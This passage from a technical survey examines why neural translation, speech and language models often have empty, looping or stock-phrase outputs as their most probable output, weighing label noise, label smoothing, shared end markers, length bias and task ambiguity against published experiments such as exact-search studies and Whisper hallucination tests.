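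Dankers and Raunak also tried a fix, Adaptive-SeqKD, which briefly trains the teacher on better data before it translates the corpus. They chose 500,000 pairs for which the teacher was very confident and its own output almost matched the target, then continued training it on them for 200 steps. Students trained by these teachers looped 59% less and had 24% less extractive memorisation, with almost the same BLEU score. The memorisation figure is uncertain because one of the five translation directions showed no improvement. Training the teacher on a random 500,000 pairs instead did not reduce looping, so the choice of data mattered. From English to German, the method still reduced looping by 28% when the teacher used a beam of width 5.

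### Stock phrases in speech recognition

Speech recognition is a naturally occurring case of many different inputs with the same wrong target. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, has a decoder that writes a transcript token by token, like a translation model. When a recording contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper often writes a sentence anyway.

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech, including animal sounds, machines and silence. The model produced words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these transcripts, and the ten most common outputs made up more than half. The transcripts also included "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a subtitling site. Barański and colleagues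 conclude that the phrases come from video transcriptions in the training data. A subtitle file may well contain "thanks for watching" at a point where only music is playing. They did not have a count of such subtitles, so the phrases themselves are the main evidence for the cause.

They also varied the beam width, which makes this one of the few recent tests of search on a model of this kind. They took 80 clips of speech that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech, sometimes overlapping it. They then checked the transcripts for loops and for phrases from a list of typical hallucinations that excludes everyday expressions such as "thank you". The table gives the results for clips where the added sound did not overlap the speech. The last two columns are the overall rate multiplied by the reported share of each kind, and one transcript can contain both.

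| Beam width | Transcripts with a detected hallucination | With a stock phrase | With a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5% | 4.9% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 13.1% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 28.2% | 14.8% | 15.2% |

Stock phrases became three times as common as the beam width increased from 1 to 5, while loops stayed at about the same level. When the added sounds overlapped the speech, stock phrases rose from 4.9 to 18.6% and loops from 16.1 to 21.0%. One would expect this if a phrase such as "thanks for watching" has a fairly improbable first word and an almost certain ending. But the study did not record token probabilities, and it tested only three narrow beam widths on a single model, without varying the training data. It is good evidence that search affects how often these phrases appear, but weaker evidence that label noise causes them.

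The problem has persisted in Whisper large-v3. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested the model with greedy search on 4,421 real recordings in which a separate detector had found no voice. It produced words for nearly all of them, and 53.6% of its outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of known stock phrases. For clips that contained speech, about 20% of outputs matched.

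Developers also use Whisper's transcripts to train other speech recognisers, usually after removing the hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this filtering hides the fault without fixing it, because it deletes the recordings for which an empty transcript would have been correct, and the new model never learns when to output nothing. The argument is reasonable, but Zolkepli did not test any models trained this way.

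Zolkepli tested further training of Whisper on recordings without speech, each paired with an empty target. In nearly all of 33 paired comparisons, the results improved when the training data also included synthetic speech containing the stock phrases. The best model wrote words for 47.8% of the recordings without speech, down from 99.9%, and correctly transcribed 82.7% of the stock phrases when someone spoke them, up from 69.8%. However, ordinary transcription got worse, with the average character error rate across 58 languages rising from 30.5% to 39.8%.

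## Exact search: what the most probable output is

Even a very wide beam can miss the mode, so the results of beam search are only indirect evidence of what a model rates most highly. An exact search settles the question for any input on which it finishes. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed one that could handle a whole test set, and found that the most probable translation of a sentence was often no text at all. (NMT is neural machine translation.)

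### Dropping branches that cannot win

The method works because an output's probability cannot rise as the output gets longer. Once a partial output is less probable than a complete output already found, none of its continuations can be the most probable output, so the search can drop the whole branch.

Stahlberg and Byrne first run an ordinary beam search and take the likelihood of its output as a lower bound. A depth-first search then follows one branch as far as it can before turning to the next, and raises the bound whenever it finds a more probable complete output. At each step it tries the end marker first, because finding a complete output early may raise the bound and eliminate more branches.

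Suppose a model gives the first token a probability of 0.50 of being "The", 0.35 of being "A" and 0.15 of being the end marker. Greedy search returns "The cat", which has probability 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.12, so the bound starts at 0.12.

| Output so far | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, then the end marker | 0.15 | Complete; raise the bound to 0.15 |
| "The" | 0.50 | Continue |
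| "The", then the end marker | 0.06 | Drop |
| "The cat" | 0.20 | Continue |
| "The cat", then the end marker | 0.12 | Drop |
| "The cat sleeps" | 0.08 | Drop |
| "The dog" | 0.14 | Drop |
| "The bird" | 0.10 | Drop |
| "A" | 0.35 | Continue |
| "A cat", "A dog" or "A bird" | 0.14 at most | Drop |

The most probable output is the empty one. Exact search can establish this without examining any continuation of "The dog" or "A cat".

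The bound greatly reduces the search in real models. Different partial outputs of the same length exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to at most one. If the bound is one in 10,000, at most 10,000 partial outputs of any given length can reach it, and the search explores only those. The bound is never lower than the probability of the empty output, which the search computes in its first step.

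Such savings are not guaranteed in general. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a search must look up exponentially many token probabilities to guarantee that it has found the mode. Length normalisation also breaks the method, because the average score per token can rise as the output grows. Stahlberg and Byrne handle this by keeping a separate bound for each output length.

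### Empty translations

Stahlberg and Byrne trained a Transformer base model on the WMT'18 English–German data, excluding the web-crawled ParaCrawl corpus, and used it to translate the 2,169 sentences of the WMT'15 news test set.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

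At width 10, nine in ten search errors were on sentences whose most probable output was empty. Beam search never returned an empty output, so it made an error on all of these sentences. It missed a non-empty most probable output on only 5.9% of all sentences. Increasing the width to 100 made the search ten times slower and still left errors on 53.6% of sentences.

Beam search misses both the empty output and a copy of the source because their first tokens are improbable. A beam of width k drops the empty output at the first step unless the end marker is among the k most probable first tokens.

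Other networks had the same problem. A recurrent model had empty modes for 47.7% of the sentences and a convolutional one for 41.2%. A larger Transformer, which Stahlberg and Byrne had tuned for the WMT'18 competition, had the best BLEU score with beam search (31.7) and the fewest empty modes (25.8%). Empty modes were most common for long sentences, and in the base model almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens had one.

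When Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty outputs by requiring translations longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable outputs were still only slightly longer than this minimum. But when they fixed the length to match the beam search output, exact search scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search with a width of 10. With the length of the human reference, it scored 37.9. With length normalisation, exact search scored 36.4 and beam search scored 36.3.

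These scores cover only the 48.3% of the test set on which the more computationally demanding searches were practical, presumably mostly the shorter sentences. On the same sentences, unrestricted exact search scored 27.2, and its outputs were on average 74% as long as the references. The brevity penalty for that length is 0.70, which accounts for the whole gap to 37.0. The modes were too short, but their words matched the references about as well as those of beam search.

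Fixing the length, like length normalisation, does not exclude copies of the source sentence, and frequent copies would have ruined the score. Copies were therefore seldom the most probable output of the right length on these sentences. They could still be more common among the longer sentences that the experiment left out, where the explanation based on copying predicts they are most likely to have the highest probability.

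### The modes of five models

Yoshida and colleagues applied the same search to a wider range of models, including three with seven billion parameters. These were LLaMA-7B, a general language model that Meta released in 2023, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained further on instructions and responses. With these models, the search's intermediate results would have filled the memory, so the researchers had to change how the search stores them. All three models received the same 1,000 instructions. A GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters was used for stories and had to add a fifth sentence to a four-sentence story.

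| Model | Inputs | Empty mode | Average probability of an empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese–English | 2,002 sentences | 57.7% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, stories | 1,571 stories | 28.7% | 4 or 5 in 10,000 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 instructions | 16% | 1.8 in 100,000 |
| Guanaco | 1,000 instructions | 7.7% | 2.5 in a million |

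The averages are geometric means. The story model gave empty outputs over four times as much probability as the translation model did, but an empty output was its most probable output only half as often. The missing sentence of a story is short, so the best ending can be fairly probable.

Outputs with probabilities this low are hard to detect by sampling. If an empty output has a probability of one in 10,000, drawing 1,000 samples per input will produce at least one empty output for about 10% of inputs. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence from other translation models and found an empty output for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the model and test set. In those cases it appeared 1.2 times on average. The output of beam search was often just as hard to find. For more than half of the English–German test sentences, it did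 not appear in the 1,000 samples.

### Why longer inputs have more empty modes

For the translation model and the three LLaMA models, Yoshida and colleagues found that the mode was empty more often when the source or the reference answer was longer. According to Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, the translation model's average probability of an empty output fell only slightly with source length, from about 10 in 100,000 for the shortest sources to 9 in 100,000 for the longest. In the LLaMA models, this probability stayed roughly the same.

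The probability of the best real translation falls much faster with length, as the theory predicts. If its tokens have an average probability of 0.7, its total probability drops below one in 10,000 at 26 tokens, and the empty output is more probable from that length on.

Individual outputs show the same contrast. For one short Chinese sentence, the most probable output was "Fortunately, they passed safely", with a probability of 7%. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable 12-token output was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." This is a good translation, but the empty output was five times as probable.

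The variety of good answers also affected whether the language models' modes were empty. Most prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a single fact, such as the name of Google's email service. The prompts for which Alpaca and Guanaco had empty modes were generally more open-ended, such as a request for date ideas. A mode can also be wrong even when it is probable. When asked for the first British instrumental to top the US charts, Alpaca assigned a probability of 15% to a sentence naming "Apache" by The Shadows, but the reference answer is "Telstar" by The Tornados.

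### A possible trace of bad training data in Alpaca

For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's most probable response was the word "nooutput" in angle brackets. It looks like a placeholder for a missing answer, and it may come directly from the training data. *Donkii* (2023) describes how Alpaca's creators obtained the 52,000 training examples by repeatedly showing an OpenAI language model sample instructions and responses and asking for new ones. Volunteers later corrected many errors in the data, and *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) lists empty and "N/A" outputs among them. Yoshida and colleagues attribute Alpaca's lower rate of empty modes to training data that always contains full responses, but these errors show that the claim is not quite right.

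There seems to be no published count of how often the placeholder occurs as a target, but very few examples could be enough to make it the most probable output. Alpaca's most probable answer to a question about listening to music attentively had a probability of about one in 12,000. If the placeholder were the target in five of the 52,000 training examples, or about one in 10,000, and the model gave it that probability for every prompt, it would be more probable than that answer.

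Yoshida and colleagues gave LLaMA the same prompts in the same format and do not report this string among its modes, so the string probably came from Alpaca's further training. Of the bad modes in the study, this one is the most likely to be a direct result of label noise, but confirming that would require searching the original data.

LLaMA often repeated the prompt instead. For one prompt, a message of about 40 words asking children to keep the cats away from a new puppy, the most probable response was the entire message again, with a likelihood of about 1 in 1,600. A likelihood that high for a text that long suggests that most of its tokens were almost certain, as they are in a copied source sentence. But LLaMA was trained on ordinary text, where repetition can be normal, so wrong targets did not necessarily cause this mode.

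### The best output of a given length

To investigate the empty modes, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of a given length. This is much slower because longer outputs have lower likelihoods, which means the search can drop fewer branches, so they only searched lengths up to 12 tokens.

The results were mostly good. For ten randomly chosen stories, they listed the most probable endings of 8, 10 and 12 tokens and judged all 30 grammatical and relevant. In another story, a girl who loves the night sky gets a telescope. The most probable ending overall was empty. The most probable seven-token ending was "Sarah loved her new telescope", which matched the human author's ending exactly and was a little under half as probable as the empty one.

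The most probable outputs of 8 to 12 tokens were usually complete sentences when the source's reference translation had at most 15 tokens. When the reference had 25 to 35 tokens, many outputs broke off for lack of room, as in "Unsurprisingly, a dozen of their 34". On a set of short sources, BLEU rose from 0.5 for the most probable outputs of any length to 5.8 for those of 12 tokens. That is still very low, partly because some references had 20 tokens.

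A few results were stranger. For a sentence about the sale of a steelworks, the most probable 10-token output was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a title from diplomatic correspondence, though the empty output was about 4,600 times as probable. The model may have learned the title as another stock target from official documents, but nobody seems to have traced it.

Apart from such exceptions, these searches are evidence against the idea that high likelihood itself makes text bad. They also agree with Stahlberg and Byrne's result for translations of the right length. In both translation models, the mode's main fault was missing text, whereas models trained with many added copies failed mostly by copying.

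### Where the empty modes come from

An exact search finds the model's most probable output, but it cannot show how training made that output the most probable. Label noise is a plausible cause in translation models, since about 0.39% of the German–English pairs in Europarl have empty targets. That is far higher than the probability of one in 10,000 that the Chinese–English model gave to empty outputs. But that model was trained on different data, and neither study counted the empty targets in its own training set.

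The story model's training data is much cleaner than translation data, so Yoshida and colleagues attribute its empty modes to model error. They suspect that the further training on stories had not fully replaced what GPT-2 had learned earlier about when a text ends. An error of only 4 or 5 parts in 10,000 was enough to make the mode empty for more than a quarter of the stories. Label noise and model error can therefore each make the mode empty by giving the empty output only a tiny probability.

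Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) give more direct evidence on the role of the task in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*. Morphological inflection means producing a particular form of a word, such as the genitive plural of the German "Bruder", and there is nearly always one right answer. They trained models on 90 languages and used exact search to find the modes. The mode of their Transformer was never empty, and accuracy was the same, 90.37%, with beam widths of 10 and 100 and with exact search. Greedy search missed the mode in only 0.68% of cases.

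The Transformer had a low rate of empty modes because its most probable word form had an average probability of about 54%, while the empty output averaged only about 0.14%. That is still more than ten times the empty output's average probability in the Chinese–English translation model. In a long translation, a wrong output with a probability of 0.14% would easily be the mode.

The second model in the study, a neural version of a hidden Markov model, did have empty modes when data were scarce. For languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples, 8.65% of its modes were empty, compared with almost none for languages with at least 10,000. For Zarma, which had 56 examples, 81% were empty. So too little training data can also lead to empty modes, even in a task with one right answer.

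A stronger test of the effect of label noise would compare the exact modes of models that differ only in the number of empty or copied targets in their training data. Neither Stahlberg and Byrne nor Yoshida and colleagues varied the data this way.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published an exact search for the unrestricted mode of a language model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is the puzzle solver in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. It uses depth-first search to find every solution to which its language model gives more than a chosen probability. If it finds any, the most probable one is the mode for that version of the puzzle.

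That solution is not always correct. Franzen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing from left to right, since it may need to solve the whole puzzle before it can fill in the first cell. They rescore every candidate on rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of the puzzle and multiply the probabilities. This method solved 71.6% of 400 public tasks. Most of these puzzles have a single right answer, so the result is weak evidence about the modes of open-ended text.

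Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied likelihood in 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. On most of their six benchmarks, answers with higher likelihood were more often correct when compared across questions. Among answers to the same question, likelihood was a poor predictor of correctness. Changing a decoding method's settings to favour more probable answers almost always raised the likelihood of the answers produced but didn't reliably improve accuracy.

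They used beams of only one to three, with length normalisation, and picked the most probable of at most 32 samples. Such a limited search would be unlikely to find an output with a probability of one in 10,000, even if it were the mode. A simple check without exact search is to compare the probability of an empty answer, which is the probability that the first token is the end marker, with the probability of the best answer that beam search finds. If the empty answer is more probable, beam search has missed a more probable output.

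## Rival explanations: output length, label smoothing and task ambiguity

Some models give an empty output more probability than any real translation even though their training data contained no empty targets, so wrong targets can't explain every bad mode. Researchers have also attributed bad modes to likelihood favouring short outputs, a training method called label smoothing, the many correct answers that some tasks allow, and the models' imperfect fit. Most of these explanations are compatible with label noise, and some work only if there is label noise or an error that acts like it.

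### Why short outputs win

Short outputs tend to have higher likelihood, since an extra token can only lower it. In 2018, Yang and colleagues used this to explain the beam search curse. They trained a recurrent network on two million Chinese–English sentence pairs. As they widened the beam, the search reached the end marker earlier, and the shorter candidates it found had better scores. Output length and BLEU both fell. Even at width 5, the translations were only 87% as long as the references.

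They then predicted the right length from the source and changed the score to correct for outputs that fell short of it. The outputs were 97 to 99% as long as the references, and wider beams helped again. BLEU on the test set rose from about 35.8 at widths near 15 to about 36.2 at widths near 40, compared with 32.9 for ordinary search at width 5.

Ott and colleagues attributed the decline in translation quality with wide beams to copied source sentences and the variety of human translations. Yang and colleagues rejected this explanation. They argued that copies occur only in corpora of European languages, and that free translations occur in every corpus but never seemed to harm phrase-based systems. Cohen's English–Chinese outputs give the point about copies some support, since they contained no copies but still got worse with wide beams. However, Fernando and colleagues later found plenty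 of copied text in English–Tamil web data, and empty or truncated targets can occur in any language.

The comparison with phrase-based systems is less convincing. Yang and colleagues note that a phrase-based system stops when it has covered the whole input, while a neural one stops when it produces an end marker. The same data could therefore easily harm one and not the other.

There is also a gap in the length explanation. Suppose a partial translation has probability P, and finishing it properly takes m more tokens with an average probability of r. Stopping now gives P · s, where s is the probability of the end marker at this point, and finishing gives P · rᵐ. The truncated output wins when

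s > rᵐ

With r = 0.7 and m = 20, the truncated output scores higher than the alternative if s, the probability the model gives the end marker in the middle of a sentence, exceeds 0.0008. If s were zero, the truncated output could never score higher, however long the alternative. Length therefore increases the effect of a small error in s but does not cause the error, which could come from training targets that break off early or from a fault in the model.

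### Too few long training examples

Provilkov and Malinin (2021), in *Multi-Sentence Resampling*, suggest that the error comes from a shortage of long training examples. They trained a Transformer on 232,000 French–English pairs and compared its outputs at beam widths of 5 and 400, without length normalisation.

| Output at width 400 | Share of sentences | Effect on overall BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Equal or better | 90% | +0.41 |
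| Cut short | 3% | −1.16 |
| Worse in some other way | 7% | −0.42 |

An output counts as cut short if it is only the beginning of the width-5 output, as when "I can do this tomorrow if you wait" becomes "I can". The few sentences cut short caused almost three quarters of the loss in BLEU, though this figure is approximate because the BLEU of a whole test set isn't an average over its sentences. They were long sentences, averaging 54 tokens at width 5 and only 9 at width 400. With length normalisation, no outputs were cut short, and BLEU held up even at width 800.

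Only 30% of the training targets had more than 30 tokens, and the wide beam began to do harm at roughly that length. Provilkov and Malinin found a similar pattern in a speech recogniser trained on audiobooks. Its training examples were longer, and the wide beam did harm only above 60 tokens. But a recording usually has one correct transcript, so low ambiguity could also explain why the recogniser handled long outputs better.

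Their remedy joins up to four random sentence pairs into one longer training example. On the French–English data, the resulting model scored higher at beam width 800 than the original model did at any width. This is good evidence that the training examples matter, but it doesn't rule out label noise as a cause, because joining sentences also dilutes wrong targets. If 1% of the targets were empty, only one in 100 million four-sentence examples would have an empty target. A target that breaks off early would usually be followed by another sentence instead of an end marker.

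Provilkov and Malinin also tried repeating long sentence pairs more often, without joining any. This helped only slightly, and it lowered quality with length normalisation. They attribute this to the lack of variety among the long sentences.

### Label smoothing as deliberate noise

Label smoothing keeps a model from becoming too sure of its training targets. Instead of giving the correct next token a target probability of one, it sets aside a share α, usually 0.1, and spreads it evenly over all V tokens in the vocabulary:

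q′(v) = (1 − α) · q(v) + α/V

A developer who uses label smoothing is deliberately adding label noise, because smoothing trains the model on the same kind of mixture that label noise produces. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the average loss is the same as if a random token replaced one target token in ten while the earlier tokens stayed correct.

In *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, Liang, Wang and Cao (2022) work out how label smoothing affects long outputs. With a smoothing weight α of 0.1, a perfectly trained model would multiply the probability of every likely token by about 0.9, which adds a penalty of log 0.9, or −0.105, per token. A 20-token translation keeps only 12% of its original likelihood. The probability of the empty output can't fall below α/V, which is about three in a million for a vocabulary size V of 32,000. A translation longer than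 121 tokens would be less likely than that minimum, even if the model were as certain as smoothing allows at every step.

Random misspellings do not make the most probable output wrong, but label smoothing can, because it gives some probability to the end marker at every step. An output that ends early avoids the reduction in probability from each token that would have followed.

To measure how much of the damage comes from smoothing, Liang and colleagues trained Transformers with and without it and translated without length normalisation.

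| Translation direction | BLEU lost from width 4 to 200, with smoothing | BLEU lost, without smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| English–German | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| English–French | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| English–Chinese | 5.8 | 3.8 |

Label smoothing increased the loss in every translation direction, but about three quarters of the total loss remained without it. Smoothing also made the models assign far too little probability to their outputs. With smoothing, the 200 outputs in the English-to-German beam had a total probability of 3.1%, although they included the human reference 13.6% of the time. Without smoothing, their total probability was 9.7%.

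*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) shows how label smoothing can make the empty output score higher than a correct translation. In the paper's German–English model without smoothing, the tokens of the reference translation had an average log-probability of −0.40. A 20-word translation therefore scored about −8.0, better than the empty output's −8.94. With smoothing, the same translation would score −10.2 and the empty output −9.41. The empty output would win even though its own probability fell slightly, because the translation's probability fell more. By these averages, smoothing lowers the length at which the empty output starts to win from about 22 tokens to 18.

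### One end marker for every length

Shi and colleagues removed all pairs with an empty side from their English–German training data, so the model never saw an end marker in first position. The end marker should therefore have been among the least probable first tokens. But without label smoothing, its log-probability in German-to-English translation was −8.94, compared with −27.5 for the least probable token.

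They trace this to the use of one end marker for all sentences. At each step, the network computes a vector that describes the current state, and the probability of a token depends on how well that token's own vector matches it. The end marker has the same vector at every position, so a model that learns to use it after 5, 10 or 20 words also gives it some probability before the first word. To test this, they gave each output length its own end marker, 512 in all, and exempted these markers from label smoothing. The table shows the share of empty outputs at beam width 512, for 200 test sentences in each direction.

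| Translation direction | One marker, with smoothing | One marker, without smoothing | Separate markers, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 52.5% | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| English–German | 52.5% | 42.5% | 2.0% |
| Japanese–Chinese | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Chinese–Japanese | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Separate markers almost eliminated empty outputs, but the German–English translations were still only 74% as long as the references. So the shared marker is the main cause of empty outputs in these models, but it can't be the only cause of short ones.

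These results rule out empty targets as the direct cause. Truncated targets remain a possible cause, because a shared marker would let a model extrapolate from them to an empty output, as Yoshida suggested.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues leaves the same question open. They suspected that the shared marker does more harm when the target's length is hard to predict from the source's. They therefore kept only the English–German pairs whose target length was among the most common 75%, or 50%, for that source length. Without smoothing, the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% with the 75% filter and to 1% with the 50% filter. But pairs with unusual lengths are also likely to include many misaligned and truncated targets, so the filter may have worked by making lengths more predictable, by removing noise, or both.

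### Translation and grammar correction

A sentence usually has many correct translations but only a few good corrections of its grammar. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, compared the two tasks using the same Transformer design, trained without label smoothing. They measured ambiguity by how much the human references for an input differ from one another:

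u = average edit distance between two references / average length of the references

The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one reference into the other. Translation was clearly more ambiguous by this measure at every sentence length.

Translation quality peaked at beam width 4 and dropped sharply beyond it. Grammar correction improved up to a width of about 10 and then stayed level. Even at width 500, beam search missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in each of the four translation directions, while grammar correction had no search errors above width 10. The best correction had 40% of the probability on average.

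Within the translation task too, among translations of similar length, more ambiguous sentences had more search errors, although the overall correlation was weak (0.24). Their 100 best outputs also accounted for less of the total probability, and this correlation was stronger (−0.53).

Stahlberg and colleagues call ambiguity a major cause, but label noise would produce the same contrast between grammar correction and translation. A single wrong output becomes the mode when the noise share exceeds a/(a + 1), where a is the probability of the best correct output in clean data. If a is 0.4, as in the average grammar correction, the threshold is 29%. If a is one in 1,000, as it could easily be for a long translation, the threshold is 0.1%. A noise rate of 1% would then be harmless in the grammar correction but ten times the threshold in the translation. As Yoshida and colleagues argued, ambiguity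 determines how much noise a task can tolerate, so the two explanations overlap.

Grammar correction has a further advantage. A copied source is nearly correct, since most of the sentence usually needs no change.

Results from Stahlberg and colleagues weaken the case that copied source sentences in particular explain why wide beams make translations worse. They had filtered their translation data by language, which should have removed most copies, but wide beams still lowered quality. They attribute the loss to short translations.

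### Changing only the ambiguity

Translation and grammar correction differ in more than ambiguity. In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) varied ambiguity while keeping the network and the target sentences the same. They cut every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length and left its translation whole. The less of the source remains, the more translations could be correct, because more sentences could begin that way. They trained Transformers on about 206,000 German–English and 231,000 Chinese–English pairs from TED talks, after removing pairs with identical sides.

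With the full source, outputs were slightly too short, a little more so with wider beams. As the source shrank, greedy outputs became far too long and wide-beam outputs far too short. The outputs also began to repeat themselves. For a talk that opens by introducing the designer Peter Skillman, a beam of width 4 with a tenth of the source produced a sentence containing "I was in the hospital" twice. Random samples from the same models had nearly the right length and no unusual repetition.

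This is roughly what one would expect if each model gives a small, fairly constant probability to stopping early. Greater ambiguity lowers the probability of every full-length output, so stopping early is more often the most probable option. Copies can't be the cause, because Riley and Chiang removed them, but truncated targets could have remained.

They also used label smoothing to test whether spreading the probability more widely is enough, but it had almost no effect on the length of the beam search outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Shi and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues. The experiments used different corpora, and nobody seems to have explained the disagreement.

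Riley and Chiang suggest a simpler cause, that the models make too little use of context. They compare these models to one that ignores context and predicts each word from its overall frequency. That model's most probable output is empty, because every sentence contains an end marker and any further word lowers the likelihood. Greedy search would write "the" forever, because "the" is more common than the end marker. The real models show milder forms of both failures.

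### A mode that represents very little

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz take the argument from ambiguity further. They argue that a bad mode is poor evidence against a model because the mode holds so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary. They tested translation between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, using models trained without label smoothing, and drew 1,000 random samples per sentence. On test sentences from a different source than the training data, the distinct samples together covered 7 to 9% of the probability for German and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali. For 87% of the Sinhala–English test sentences, no two of the 1,000 samples were the same.

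Yet the samples as a group looked much like real translations. On held-out sentences similar to the training data, they were about as long as the references and contained words and word pairs at fairly similar rates. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and matched the training data less well. The models had therefore learned roughly how long translations should be, even though searching for the most probable translation favoured short outputs.

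This is a strong argument against judging a model by its mode, but it doesn't explain why the mode is bad. If the most probable output were an arbitrary choice among good translations, it would be a good translation. For the mode to be bad, a bad output must be more probable than every good one. Ambiguity makes this easier by spreading probability over many good translations, but something else, such as label noise, label smoothing or a badly fitted end marker, must give the bad output its probability.

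Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which selects an output that is similar to the model's other samples. This makes the source of a bad output less important. Among 1,000 distinct samples, an empty output is as frequent as any other, but it resembles none of them, so MBR decoding would not select it.

### Errors in a closely fitted model

If bad modes come from a poor fit, they should disappear as the model improves. He, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for this in individual sentences in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors*. For a large English–German Transformer, widening the beam from 5 to 100 lowered BLEU from 28.9 to 27.4, but of the 3,004 test sentences, 1,968 kept the same score, 506 improved and only 530 got worse. The losses were concentrated in the sentences where the likelihood had risen most, as one would expect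 if wide beams occasionally find a bad output to which the model assigns a very high likelihood.

He and colleagues also ran an exact search that required outputs at least a quarter as long as the source. For more than 70% of the sentences, beam search with a width of 5 had found the most probable output. That is much more often than in the exact searches of Stahlberg and Byrne, partly because the length rule excludes empty outputs. After nearly 100 days, the search was still unfinished for 685 of the English–German sentences, which had the least probable translations.

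To fit the training data more closely, they trained models without label smoothing or dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and tested them on 2,000 sentences from that data. These models predicted more than 95% of the tokens correctly. Exact search still scored worse than beam search, but the gap was smaller, at 1.3 BLEU points instead of 3.2 from English to German and 1.7 instead of 2.9 from German to English.

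Even with a token accuracy of 95%, a 25-token sentence would be entirely correct only 28% of the time if errors were independent. One small difference can also change the likelihood a lot. In one example, the model's output and the reference differed only in "of the countries" versus "in the countries", but the output was about 90 times more probable than the reference.

He et al. conclude that the training objective is partly to blame, because it rewards the correct next token after correct earlier ones but never directly compares whole outputs. They did not check their training data for wrong targets, so noise could still have caused some of the bad outputs. They also compared saved versions of a model from different points in training and found no strong link between the model's accuracy and the BLEU lost to wide beams. Noise could produce this result, since a model that fits noisy data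 better also fits the noise better.

*Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (Kulikov, Welleck and Cho) rules out wrong targets by using an artificial language. It has seven tokens and sequences of at most ten, so the researchers could compute the probability of all 12 million or so possible sequences. They then followed the most probable ones from the true distribution to a random training sample, to a network trained on that sample, and finally to the outputs of a search. Their measure is the mode recovery cost:

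Oₖ(p ‖ q) = the smallest k′ for which the top k′ sequences of q include all of the top k of p

If the three most probable sequences of p rank 1st, 4th and 30th in q, the cost is 30.

The true distribution was random, highly regular or a mixture of the two. In the mixture, sequences followed a pattern, but there were also exceptions with high probability. It caused the most trouble at every stage:

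- **Data collection:** a sample of 100,000 sequences already misplaced many of the true modes, and the cost was clearly highest for the mixture.
- **Learning:** networks trained on 500,000 sequences from the mixture were much worse at recovering the true modes than the training sample itself.
- **Decoding:** a beam of width 500 missed more of the network's own top sequences when the training data came from the mixture.

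So a model can lose the true modes without any label noise. But the measure doesn't show whether the sequences that replace them are bad, and real sentences are much longer than these sequences. The difficulty with exceptions may also be relevant to noise, because a copied source is an exception to the usual pattern of translation. Ott and colleagues found that their models spread the probability of exact copies over near-copies.

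The problem is also less visible in some newer models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) describes a large language model fine-tuned on 100,000 sentence pairs. In German-to-English translation, wider beams raised its BLEU score but barely changed how closely its translations matched the references in meaning. Cleaner data, a better fit or a more concentrated distribution could each explain this.

### Separating the explanations

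Of these explanations, only label noise accounts for the controlled experiment by Ott and colleagues. Their models used the same source sentences, network and training method, but wider beams reduced translation quality only when the training data contained copies. Length and ambiguity may have worsened the damage, but they can't explain the difference between the models.

Noise is also the best explanation for the placeholder "nooutput", which was Alpaca's most probable response to 46 of 1,000 prompts. Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, reports that this tag appears 28 times in the 52,000 training examples, or about once in 1,900. A general bias toward short outputs would not favor this string over other short ones.

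Label noise can't explain why separate end markers almost eliminated empty outputs when the sentence pairs stayed the same, or why the networks in the artificial language lost the true modes. It can at most partly explain why the English–German models produced empty outputs without having seen an empty target. Truncated targets might have contributed, but nobody has counted them.

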